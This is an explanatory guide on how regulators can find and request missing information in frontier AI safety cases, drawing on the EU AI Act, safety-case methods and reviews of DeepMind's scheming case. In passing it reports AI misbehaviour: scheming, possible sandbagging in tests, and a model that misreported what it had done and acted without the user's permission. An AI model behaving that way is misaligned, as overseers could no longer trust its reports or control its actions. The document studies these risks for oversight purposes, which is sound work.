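# How regulators should ask AI developers for information missing from a safety case

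## What is an AI safety case, and when is information missing from it?

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, together with the evidence behind that argument. The system's developer writes it, usually before a major decision such as whether to release a product, and a separate reviewer examines it first. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before licensing a company to build or operate. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

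*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of safety cases to a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, energy and transport companies had mostly relied on specific design rules to show that their equipment was safe. After the accidents, critics said that these rules gave companies little reason to examine their own systems thoroughly. A safety case requires the company to do that examination. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the company's argument is convincing, so a gap in the case counts against the developer.

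Critics say that safety cases give false comfort because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement in the safety case for which the developer offers evidence. Evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, expert judgements or records of how the company runs its reviews. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claims, and from the smaller claims to the conclusion that the system is safe enough. A safety case also needs an objective, which defines "safe enough", and a scope, which specifies the conditions under which the argument holds.

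Suppose a developer wants to offer a chat model to anyone with a free account. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is for the model to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer's central claim is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Its evidence includes test results on dangerous tasks, expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous, and a report from outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The argument is that the experts named the abilities that matter, the tests would have detected them, and the model showed none. If the experts overlooked an ability, clean test results don't show that the model lacks it. The scope covers this model behind this interface, with an allowance for the gains that a year of better prompting might bring. If the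 model improves beyond that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

Safety researchers call this an inability argument. A developer whose model does have dangerous abilities needs a different argument. It can argue that outside controls would stop the model from doing harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. In 2024 nobody had well-established methods for supporting any of these alternatives, and Buhl and colleagues expected developers to need them as models improved.

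A gap is information that the reviewer needs to judge a claim but has not received. Many gaps are harmless. A gap is decision-relevant if at least one plausible answer would change the regulator's decision. In the chat model example, the developer might leave out how hard its testers worked to get the model's best performance, an effort known as elicitation. The reviewer then cannot tell whether the model lacks a capability or the testers did not try hard enough to find it. If the developer leaves out the brand of computer that the testers used, the reviewer can probably ignore the omission.

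### What developers submit today

The most detailed safety document that a regulator now receives as a matter of routine is probably the EU's Model Report. The EU's AI Act puts four duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others drew up, turns those duties into specific commitments. Companies may sign it or show compliance in some other way. A company that signs must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*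 (2025), a plain-language summary, the report has to contain:

- a description of the model, its abilities and tendencies, how the developer trained it, and its current and intended uses
- the reasons for proceeding, meaning why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it allowed, and what foreseeable circumstances would undo that justification
- the risk assessment, including the developer's assumptions about use, the tests and how it scored them, its elicitation methods, and five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
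- the safety and security measures, with the limits of the safety measures
- an outline of the developer's plans for the next six months, including differences it expects in future models
- reports from independent outside evaluators, or a justification for not engaging any
- changes that the model brings to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training method.

The developer hands all this over unredacted, unless national security law prevents it. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. Signatories also keep fuller records, which they must supply if the AI Office asks: detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and the evaluations, the key decisions in the risk assessment, and the reasons for choosing one method over another.

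The reasons for proceeding come closest to a safety case, because they require the developer to argue for a conclusion. But a developer could supply every item on the list and still leave the reader to work out which test supports which statement. System cards, which describe a new model and its test results, are less like safety cases, as are the risk reports that some developers publish on the dangers they see in their models. Buhl and colleagues thought that system cards "arguably already make inability arguments", though a reviewer has to extract those arguments. Developers also publish frameworks that describe how the whole company handles risk. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code. Following a framework does not make a model safe unless the framework is sound, so a safety case would also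 have to defend the framework's thresholds for that particular model.

Few of these documents are full safety cases, and in 2024 regulators were not well equipped to ask for more. Buhl and colleagues reported that the methods were at an early stage and that regulators still had to build the capacity and expertise to review safety cases. They suggested that regulators might want to wait until they could tell developers more clearly what they expected.

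The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requests for information, began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for a requirement of "structured safety documentation" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but it called that an "aspirational north star" and did not demand one outright. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI counted safety cases among its new processes and said that a model must pass a safety review to advance to each stage. At the end of that month, it proposed that developers across the industry show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, as reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes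 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

This gives a regulator only limited help. The September guidelines cover training but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out. Buyers and users are exposed to a model when it is deployed. Under the guidelines, OpenAI's own research lead, head of safety and chief scientist approve training runs. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Academic work is also at an early stage, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". The Commission now has the power to demand documents, but it also needs people who can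 judge them.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer submits a safety case for a new model. One of its claims is that fewer than 1% of serious misuse attempts get past the model's safeguards. The evidence for this claim is 40 red-team attempts, none of which succeeded. Two employees made all 40 attempts in one week, on an earlier version of the model.

All of this may be true, but the developer has not written down the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. To accept the claim, the reviewer must assume that two employees attack a model much as determined outsiders would, that the version they attacked is as well protected as the release version, and that 40 attempts are enough to support a figure as low as 1%. If the safeguards let through 2% of attempts, double the claimed limit, and the attempts were independent, all 40 would still fail about 45% of the time.

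### Withheld, undone, unfavourable or disputed

A reviewer may find the 1% claim unproven in any of four situations, and the regulator can resolve only one of them by asking for more information.

The developer may have the information but not have sent it. The two employees probably kept transcripts of their attempts and notes on the kinds of misuse they tried. A request is appropriate here and may be all the regulator needs. In the EU, the Code requires signatories to supply further random samples from their evaluations when the AI Office asks for them.

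Information can also be missing because nobody has done the work. If no one has attacked the release version, the developer has no results to send. A request can still get the developer to confirm in writing that the test never took place, which is useful to have on record. Someone then has to run the test, and the regulator has to decide what may happen to the model in the meantime. Developers face the same problem internally. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller training runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

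The developer may also have supplied the information, but the result is bad. Suppose the invented developer repeats its test on the release version and 6 of 200 attempts get through, a rate of 3%. The information is no longer missing. A regulator may fairly ask whether the test was faulty, if it would ask the same about a good result, but further questions would only delay a decision. OpenAI faced bad test results in September 2026 and dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that thezvi reprints, that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI made that decision itself, based on its own tests, and a regulator cannot count on every developer to do the same.

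Finally, the two sides may have the same information and disagree about what it means. The developer might say that its employees know the safeguards better than any outsider, so 40 failures are strong evidence. The reviewer might answer that people who built the safeguards tend to overlook the weaknesses they left in them. More transcripts will not settle this. The regulator needs either a standard for how much testing a claim of 1% requires or an outside expert. Otherwise, it has to decide the point itself and give its reasons. Such disputes will probably be common. Buhl and colleagues noted that experts already disagreed about how much assurance existing techniques provide, and expected the disagreement to grow with future systems.

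A reviewer can't tell from the file whether the developer withheld a test or nobody ran it, because the test is missing either way. The regulator therefore has to ask whether the missing information exists before choosing a remedy. A single claim can also raise several of these problems, as the invented claim does.

Outside assessors have begun to record such differences. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations access to its internal work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reprints the terms published by one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo will test four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, and will list the questions it could not assess. It may also say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something that staff told Apollo, and how that limits its conclusions. Readers of Apollo's reports should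 be able to tell whether it found no problem or could not answer the question.

### From submission to decision

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer produces the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. A regulator is often both reviewer and decision-maker. Most of the work of asking for missing information happens during the review.

After the developer submits its safety case, the reviewer compares each claim with its evidence and looks for specific reasons to doubt the claim, which safety engineers call defeaters. The reviewer records every question that matters as a numbered open issue. For the 1% claim, these issues might be the content of the 40 attempts, the differences between the two versions of the model, and the small number of attempts.

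The regulator then sends a request for information, a written demand or invitation to supply specific information by a set date. For each open question, the regulator sets a closure criterion, the condition under which it will treat the question as answered. The developer replies with the transcripts and says that nobody has tested the release version. The reviewer reads the transcripts and closes the question about them if they meet the criterion. The question about the release version stays open, and the regulator may ask the developer to run a new test and report back.

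When further questions would add nothing, the regulator writes its finding. It either accepts the claim or makes a deficiency finding, which is a formal conclusion that what the developer supplied does not allow, or does not support, a claim of adequate safety. The regulator then decides separately whether to accept the release. If it finds the evidence for the 1% claim deficient, it might still accept a release to a small group of users while the developer runs the missing test, provided the law lets it set that condition.

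How much time this can take depends on when the developer has to submit. A nuclear operator waits for approval before it builds, so a slow answer delays its own project. Under the EU Code, a developer must submit its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, and may get 15 more days if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report at once. The AI Office may therefore be writing its first questions about a model that the public already uses, and the public is exposed for longer if the developer is slow to answer. The model can also change during the review. Signatories must update the report when a change seriously undermines their reasons for proceeding and, for their most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions. A regulator that spends those months on the invented developer's 40 attempts could end up with a full account of a model that is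 two versions old.

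## How does a reviewer find the gaps that matter?

A reviewer finds gaps by breaking the developer's argument into parts and looking for reasons to doubt each one. Developers usually write the argument as running text, which makes separate claims hard to tell apart. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues often prefer a diagram for this reason, though they warn that a clear diagram can still show a poor argument. For a short case, an indented list on one page is enough.

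### Taking the argument apart

The reviewer starts by restating in one sentence the top claim, which is the conclusion of the whole case. The sentence should name the system, the setting, the harm that the developer rules out and how long the claim should hold. Any of these that the reviewer can't find in the file is a gap.

Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had several such blanks. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Six outsiders reviewed the published case and found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "the model" included the tools and memory that engineers might attach to it (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). The setting was "internal deployment",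 which could mean use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers had to supply their own threshold for severe harm: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Next, the reviewer breaks the top claim into subclaims. In Hawkins and colleagues' insulin pump example, the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use splits into one claim for each hazard, such as low blood sugar, electric shock or infection. The reviewer keeps splitting until a single test report or analysis could support each subclaim. The developer will have relied on some subclaims without writing them down. The pump argument only works if the list of hazards is complete, so the list's completeness is also a subclaim.

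The reviewer then matches each piece of evidence to the subclaim it supports and marks every subclaim that has none. A developer can name a type of evidence without supplying any. For example, DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for one subclaim, "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", but the outside reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph comparing the AI with human employees. The reviewer can put aside any evidence that supports no subclaim. Hawkins and colleagues complain that people who write safety cases include material "just in case".

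### Looking for reasons to doubt

With the argument laid out, the reviewer searches for defeaters. In 2013 Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, sorted them into three kinds according to what they attack. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim with a counter-example. Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat.
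- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is too young to do it.

Goodenough and colleagues' longer example is a medical device with a keypad. The claim is that nobody will misread the markings on the keys. The evidence is a design review that found nothing ambiguous and logs that recorded no user errors. They ask whether the experts reviewed the current design, whether their review was sound and whether the logs are accurate. Even accurate logs might not show a problem if there were too few trials, or if the users or the conditions were unusual. In the example, the developer has dealt with four of these six doubts.

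Goodenough and colleagues write this result as 4|6, read "four out of six". They took the idea from the philosopher Francis Bacon. On this view, a successful test adds confidence only when someone can name the doubt it removes. The method grew into what engineers now call eliminative argumentation. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method does not define how much confidence should rise when someone resolves a doubt, so a trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one. Goodenough and colleagues care more about the remaining doubts than the score, and a regulator should too.

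Earlier work by Hawkins and colleagues uses the term assurance deficit for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a claim. They note that software tests can fail to support a claim because the testers used a different version of the software, covered too few situations, departed from the procedure or had a faulty way of telling a pass from a failure. They call deficits "blind spots" because the missing evidence could be good or bad. When a regulator asks for information to fill a deficit, the defeater is its reason for asking.

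In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby combined the argument for safety with a systematic search for defeaters. Under their method, the developer must resolve each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes a more radical method, eliminative argumentation, in which users argue for safety by refuting every reason why the top claim could be false. A regulator need not choose between the two methods, because the developer has already written the argument for safety and the reviewer only has to supply the doubts.

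None of these methods makes the search mechanical. Gohar (2025) observes in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* that the search still has no fixed structure, and as a start sorts real defeaters into seven broad categories. According to *Defeater Cards* (2026), engineers also have no systematic way to document how they found a doubt and why they closed it, which makes audits easier to game. A reviewer should therefore log every doubt, including those dropped, and briefly explain why they were dropped.

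### Trials on frontier AI

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case is the fullest trial so far. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of both.

The reviewers attacked the first half, the subclaim that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, with two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both examples are rebutting defeaters, and neither incident required stealth. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because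 Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could answer that both were accidents and that its claim concerned deliberate sabotage, but it would then have to write that limit into the claim.

On the second half, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, which was that the model would lack such stealth in real use. The reviewers also found no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed in the tests.

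The review took about four person-months, for one round with little contact with DeepMind. The reviewers spent part of that time building risk analyses and system descriptions that DeepMind had not published. With closer contact, they wrote, they could have rejected the case early and asked for that material before going further, which is what a regulator with the power to ask should do. There is less evidence for the method itself. One team reviewed one case, so nobody knows how much a careful reader would have found without the method. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case for a release decision or meant it only as research, and the reviewers held it to the stricter standard for a release decision.

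Numerical confidence estimates have been less useful. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One claim in the template was that monitoring would detect every novel cyber attack within a day, which is open to doubt because serious attacks may stay secret. The part they studied had seven components. If all seven must hold and are independent of each other, 95% confidence in that part of the argument requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The team thought developers would find such confidence very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future.

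The same team had 50 copies of a small language model play experts and estimate how likely each of eight doubts was to prove right. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, too close together to help much in deciding what to ask first. The team's criteria for ranking doubts are more practical: how much the doubt would damage the argument, how likely it is to prove right, and how much effort it would take to resolve. The team also recommends bringing in people from outside the developer whose explicit job is to find flaws.

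In a third trial, described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagined a robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Some of the doubts they raised were about time. The company might be slow to respond after it detected a problem, the AI might improve while the safety claim was still in force, and robots already sold might contain bad code. They also looked for simplifications in the argument and asked whether each was "true enough" for the decision. They report that this work changed the design of the system as well as the safety case. The team was testing its own method on a company it had made up, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

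### Checking against a list

A reviewer can also skip the argument and compare the submission with a list of things that a good report should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up such a list in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, for chemical and biological dangers. A developer that follows STREAM reports, among other things:

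- which threat the test relates to, with a sample question and answer
- the number of questions and how the developer graded the answers
- the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the elicitation methods
- the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how human experts did on the same test, or why that comparison would not make sense
- the developer's conclusion, and what result would have proved it wrong.

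*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the list to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts worked separately and then met to settle their differences. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. None of the three developers gave sample questions, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified their conclusions.

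Some of these omissions were serious. The Gemini report compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest, although the experts took a harder version of one test. A reader of the original chart could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

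An important omission can be small, as the o3 report shows. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which it had to pick the single correct answer, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a gain that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but not how that format might affect the scores.

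A reviewer who only maps arguments could easily miss that. Two equal scores seem to support the claim that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, and few people would think to question the answer format without a checklist to prompt them. A checklist also makes developers easier to compare, though Reed and colleagues say that scoring still required judgement and that they settled a few disagreements by majority vote.

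But a reviewer can't tell from a checklist whether the developer ran the right test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations or conclusions. A developer could meet every criterion with a perfect account of a test that has little to do with its claim. DeepMind had released its scheming tests publicly, and one of the reviewers' main objections was to the premise that severe harm requires stealth, an objection that no list of facts about a test would have led them to.

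It makes sense to run the checklist first, since it is probably quicker, and then map only the claims the decision depends on. Hawkins and colleagues allow for the same selectivity in large safety cases, where defending every step may be impractical. A regulator has to be more selective than they were. Four person-months is about three weeks of full-time work for six people, if the work can be divided evenly, and under the EU Code the public may already be using the model.

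### Would any answer change the decision?

Either method will turn up more gaps than a regulator should ask about. To choose among them, the reviewer writes down the decisions that are still open, such as accepting the release, limiting it or refusing it. For each gap, the reviewer then lists the plausible answers and the decision each would lead to. The list includes "nobody checked" and the worst answer that would not be very surprising. A gap is decision-relevant, and the question stays, if the answers would lead to different decisions. Otherwise, the reviewer drops the question and records why.

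Hawkins and colleagues proposed a similar scheme, in which a developer can leave a deficit in place if investigating it is sufficiently unlikely to reveal a problem, or if the rest of the argument would still hold if it did. One deficit in the insulin pump example is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. Nobody had reported such a fault in the software, and tests of the finished pump would have exposed the error anyway, so a regulator would have no good reason to ask the company about it.

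The test can go wrong when the reviewer considers each gap separately. Suppose a developer supports a claim with a red-team exercise and an automated test. The reviewer might excuse a gap in either one because the other also supports the claim. But if the developer ran both on an old version of the model, neither can make up for a gap in the other. Hawkins and colleagues advise checking whether separate lines of argument share a weakness, and a reviewer should do this before dropping any question.

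A more basic objection is that reviewers can't foresee which answers matter. They can list only the answers they imagine, and the one that overturns a safety case may not be on the list. The virology test supports this. When OpenAI published its o3 report, SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format. A reviewer who listed the possible answers to a question about format could reasonably have decided that none of them mattered, and would have been wrong. Goodenough and colleagues concede that doubts never run out. In practice, they write, people stop when no further doubt seems credible, and what seems credible depends on who is judging.

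The objection is right about some gaps, but it doesn't justify asking about everything. Any competent reviewer could have foreseen that the first gaps in DeepMind's case, such as what counted as severe harm and who would use the model, would matter. For gaps that are harder to foresee, the regulator can ask a few exploratory questions, perhaps two or three per case, and label them as exploratory so the developer knows that the regulator has no particular doubt in mind and won't delay the decision for the answers. If an answer raises a specific doubt, the reviewer opens a numbered issue and applies the test to it like any other.

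But a developer that knows which questions are exploratory may put its least effort into them. And unless the regulator limits their number, it will end up with the long list again, relabelled as exploratory. The regulator can also help its reviewers think of more possible gaps. In the DeepMind review, the six reviewers each read the case alone before discussing it, so that the first opinion voiced would not influence the others.

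### Ranking the gaps in the invented case

The hypothetical developer's full claim is that fewer than 1% of serious misuse attempts will succeed against the release version, as ordinary users will access it. The developer hasn't specified who would make those attempts or over what period. Its only evidence is that the two employees spent a week trying to misuse an earlier version and failed.

The claim depends on at least five subclaims:

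| Subclaim | Evidence in the file | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The release version is as well protected as the version tested | None | The safeguards may have changed (undermining) |
| The two employees attack as well as determined outsiders | None | They may lack skill or time (undercutting) |
| The attempts cover the kinds of misuse that outsiders would try | None | They may all be alike (undercutting) |
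| Every attempt that the developer scored as a failure really failed | The developer's count | Partial help may have counted as failure (undermining) |
| Enough attempts failed to support a figure of 1% | 40 failures | 40 may be too few (undercutting) |

Goodenough and colleagues raised largely the same doubts about a keypad. The reviewer has no rebutting defeater yet, but can look for one without involving the developer, by searching for public reports of people who got past the safeguards. Suppose the search finds nothing.

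STREAM does not formally apply here because its first version leaves out red-teaming. A reviewer who used its questions anyway would probably notice the missing details about the version tested, the scoring and the number of attempts. But STREAM has no direct question about the attackers' skill, and it would not show the reviewer which gap to pursue first.

For that, the reviewer needs to know what the regulator can still decide. Forty attempts are too few to establish a rate below 1%, however good the other answers are, so the regulator already knows that it can't accept the claim as written. It can still decide whether to allow a release to a small group of users while the developer runs a larger test, or to allow no release until that test is done. The reviewer ranks the gaps by how much they bear on that choice, and by how easily the developer can answer:

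1. **The version tested.** If the developer has changed only the model's writing style since the test, the 40 failures still count as evidence. If it has rebuilt the safeguards, there is no evidence about the product that people will use, and the regulator should allow no release yet. The other four questions then become requirements for the new test. The developer can answer this one from its own change records.

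2. **The skill and time of the attackers.** Two specialists who spent the whole week trying to break the safeguards would make a limited release easier to defend. Two product staff who tried for an hour between meetings would probably have failed against weak safeguards too, so their failure is poor evidence of strong ones.

3. **How the testers chose the attempts.** The 40 attempts could be 40 different methods of attack or 40 rewordings of one. If they are rewordings, the regulator knows almost nothing about the other methods. This gap ranks below the attackers' skill because skilled attackers are more likely to have varied their methods.

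4. **How the developer scored success.** If an attempt counted as a success only when the model gave complete instructions, a dangerous partial answer went down as a failure. Rescoring a single attempt would turn a clean record into a success rate of 2.5%. The transcripts that show how the attempts varied should mostly answer this question too.

5. **Sample size.** The reviewer already knows that there were 40 attempts, so the missing information is whether the developer made others and left them out. A few hundred more failures, by other people on the release version, could change the decision. A few hundred more by the same two employees on the old version would not, because the first two doubts would remain.

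## What is a regulator allowed to ask for?

A regulator needs a legal power to require a developer to answer its questions. For general-purpose AI models on the EU market, Article 91 of the AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, which exercises it through the AI Office.

### Article 91

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documentation that the Act already requires from developers, under Article 53 for all general-purpose models and Article 55 for those with systemic risk. The Commission may also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies with the Act.

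The Commission can ask for a required document simply because the law requires it, but additional information must be necessary, and the Commission has to be able to explain why. In the invented case, the developer's formal record of its red-team test is probably a required document. The two employees' own notes and the list of changes between the two versions of the model are probably additional information.

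Information is necessary in this sense if it helps the Commission judge whether the developer has met a duty under the Act, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. A reviewer who wants to know how the employees chose their attempts should therefore connect the question to a duty, such as the duty to evaluate the model. The duties are broad enough to cover most gaps that matter to the decision. A question would be much harder to defend as necessary if no plausible answer could change the decision.

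Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Article 91 does not prescribe its form. The regulator can use the dialogue to learn which records exist and what the developer calls them, so that it can name them in the request. It is also a good place to ask exploratory questions, which are harder to justify as necessary in a formal request.

The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also prompt a request. The panel has to substantiate its need, and the information must be "necessary and proportionate" for its tasks. It cannot send the request itself. The AI Office assesses whether to issue one, according to Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*.

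A request is proportionate if the work it causes is reasonable given what the regulator stands to learn. Article 91 mentions proportionality only for requests that the panel prompts, but the Commission would be unwise to treat its other requests as exempt. EU competition law also refers only to "necessary" information, and companies have still challenged requests under it as disproportionate.

Every request under Article 91 must contain five things:

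- the legal basis
- the purpose
- the information that the Commission requires
- the period within which the developer must supply it
- the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Article 91 does not limit the number of questions or set a minimum time for answering them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, does not add such limits, because its procedural rules cover only model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. In those proceedings, a developer gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The regulation also confirms that the Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so it can send a request without first accusing anyone of breaking the law.

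The Commission's powers cover new models from August 2026 and models that were on the market before August 2025 from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Developers that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect more requests and will have to give more detail, according to the Commission's guidelines as cited in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

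### Does the developer have to answer?

If the request falls under Article 91, the developer "shall supply the information requested". Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The term "simple request" causes some confusion, because in EU law it usually means a request that the recipient may ignore. The AI Act does provide for simple requests, but in a separate article, *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which lawmakers added in 2026. It covers certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, rather than the models inside them. According to commentary published by Mondaq, these are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. For these, the AI Office can choose between a simple request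 and a formal decision.

| | Request to a model developer (Article 91) | Simple request about an AI system (Article 75a) | Decision about an AI system (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which answers can lead to a fine? | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading ones, or none at all | Incorrect or misleading ones | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading ones |
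| Must the request mention the right to go to court? | No | No | Yes |

Article 91 probably does not allow for voluntary requests. When lawmakers wanted a voluntary request, they wrote into Article 75a that the company has no obligation to reply, and Article 91 has no such sentence. The Act also lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring an Article 91 request, which would make little sense if answering were optional. A developer might argue that Article 91 also covers voluntary requests because it never uses the word "decision" and does not require the Commission to mention the right to go to court, but this is weaker evidence.

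Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that outsiders did not know whether the Commission's 2026 letters to OpenAI and Anthropic were simple requests or formal decisions. If the Commission sent them under Article 91, both companies had to answer either way. A regulator can avoid such doubts by citing the article in the first line of its letter and saying which questions are voluntary.

A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model is subject to both articles. For the chatbot, the AI Office has powers that Article 91 does not provide. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU, ask staff for explanations and order the company to keep data. Such an order could stop the company from deleting test transcripts during a review. But these powers are for enforcing the rules on AI systems, so the AI Office could use them only to investigate a question about the chatbot's compliance,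 not simply to get more material about the model.

### The fine for not answering

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum fine for model developers, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101(1)(b) applies this maximum to a developer that fails to comply with an Article 91 request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send the developer its preliminary findings, and hear the developer's reply.

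The two limits on the fine are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for not answering.

Christoph gives a lower cap on fines related to information requests, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such figure. The lower cap may come from Article 99(5), which, according to Mondaq's commentary, sets the same amounts for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about AI systems. For the company with €10 billion in turnover, the mistake would make the maximum fine appear to be €100 million instead of €300 million.

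Few fines are likely to come near the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and set a proportionate amount. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. A developer that thinks a request is unlawful could refuse it and defend the refusal in court, but it would risk a fine.

### The cement case

The best guide to what the Court of Justice of the European Union would require of a request for information is *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). The court annulled the European Commission's request to a cement company because the Commission had not explained clearly enough what it was investigating.

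The Commission suspected cement companies of dividing up markets and coordinating prices. It inspected company premises in November 2008 and September 2009, then sent HeidelbergCement, a German producer, three requests for information. In December 2010 it opened formal proceedings against HeidelbergCement and seven other companies. In March 2011 it ordered HeidelbergCement to complete a 94-page questionnaire, with 11 sets of questions about transactions in 12 countries over 10 years. The company had two weeks to answer the set on contacts and meetings and 12 weeks to answer the rest. When the company asked for another 18 weeks, the Commission refused but offered to consider shorter extensions for particular questions.

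The Commission gave its reasons in two short paragraphs. It wrote that it was investigating restrictions on imports, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in the markets for cement and "related products". The lower court, the General Court, called these reasons very general and open to criticism but accepted them, and the Court of Justice then rejected them.

Its reasoning was that the Commission may demand only necessary information, and whether information is necessary depends on what the Commission wants it for. If the stated purpose is vague, the company can't tell which questions it has to answer, and a court can't check whether the Commission has asked for too much. The Commission did not have to reveal all its evidence or give an exact legal analysis, but it did have to state clearly what it suspected.

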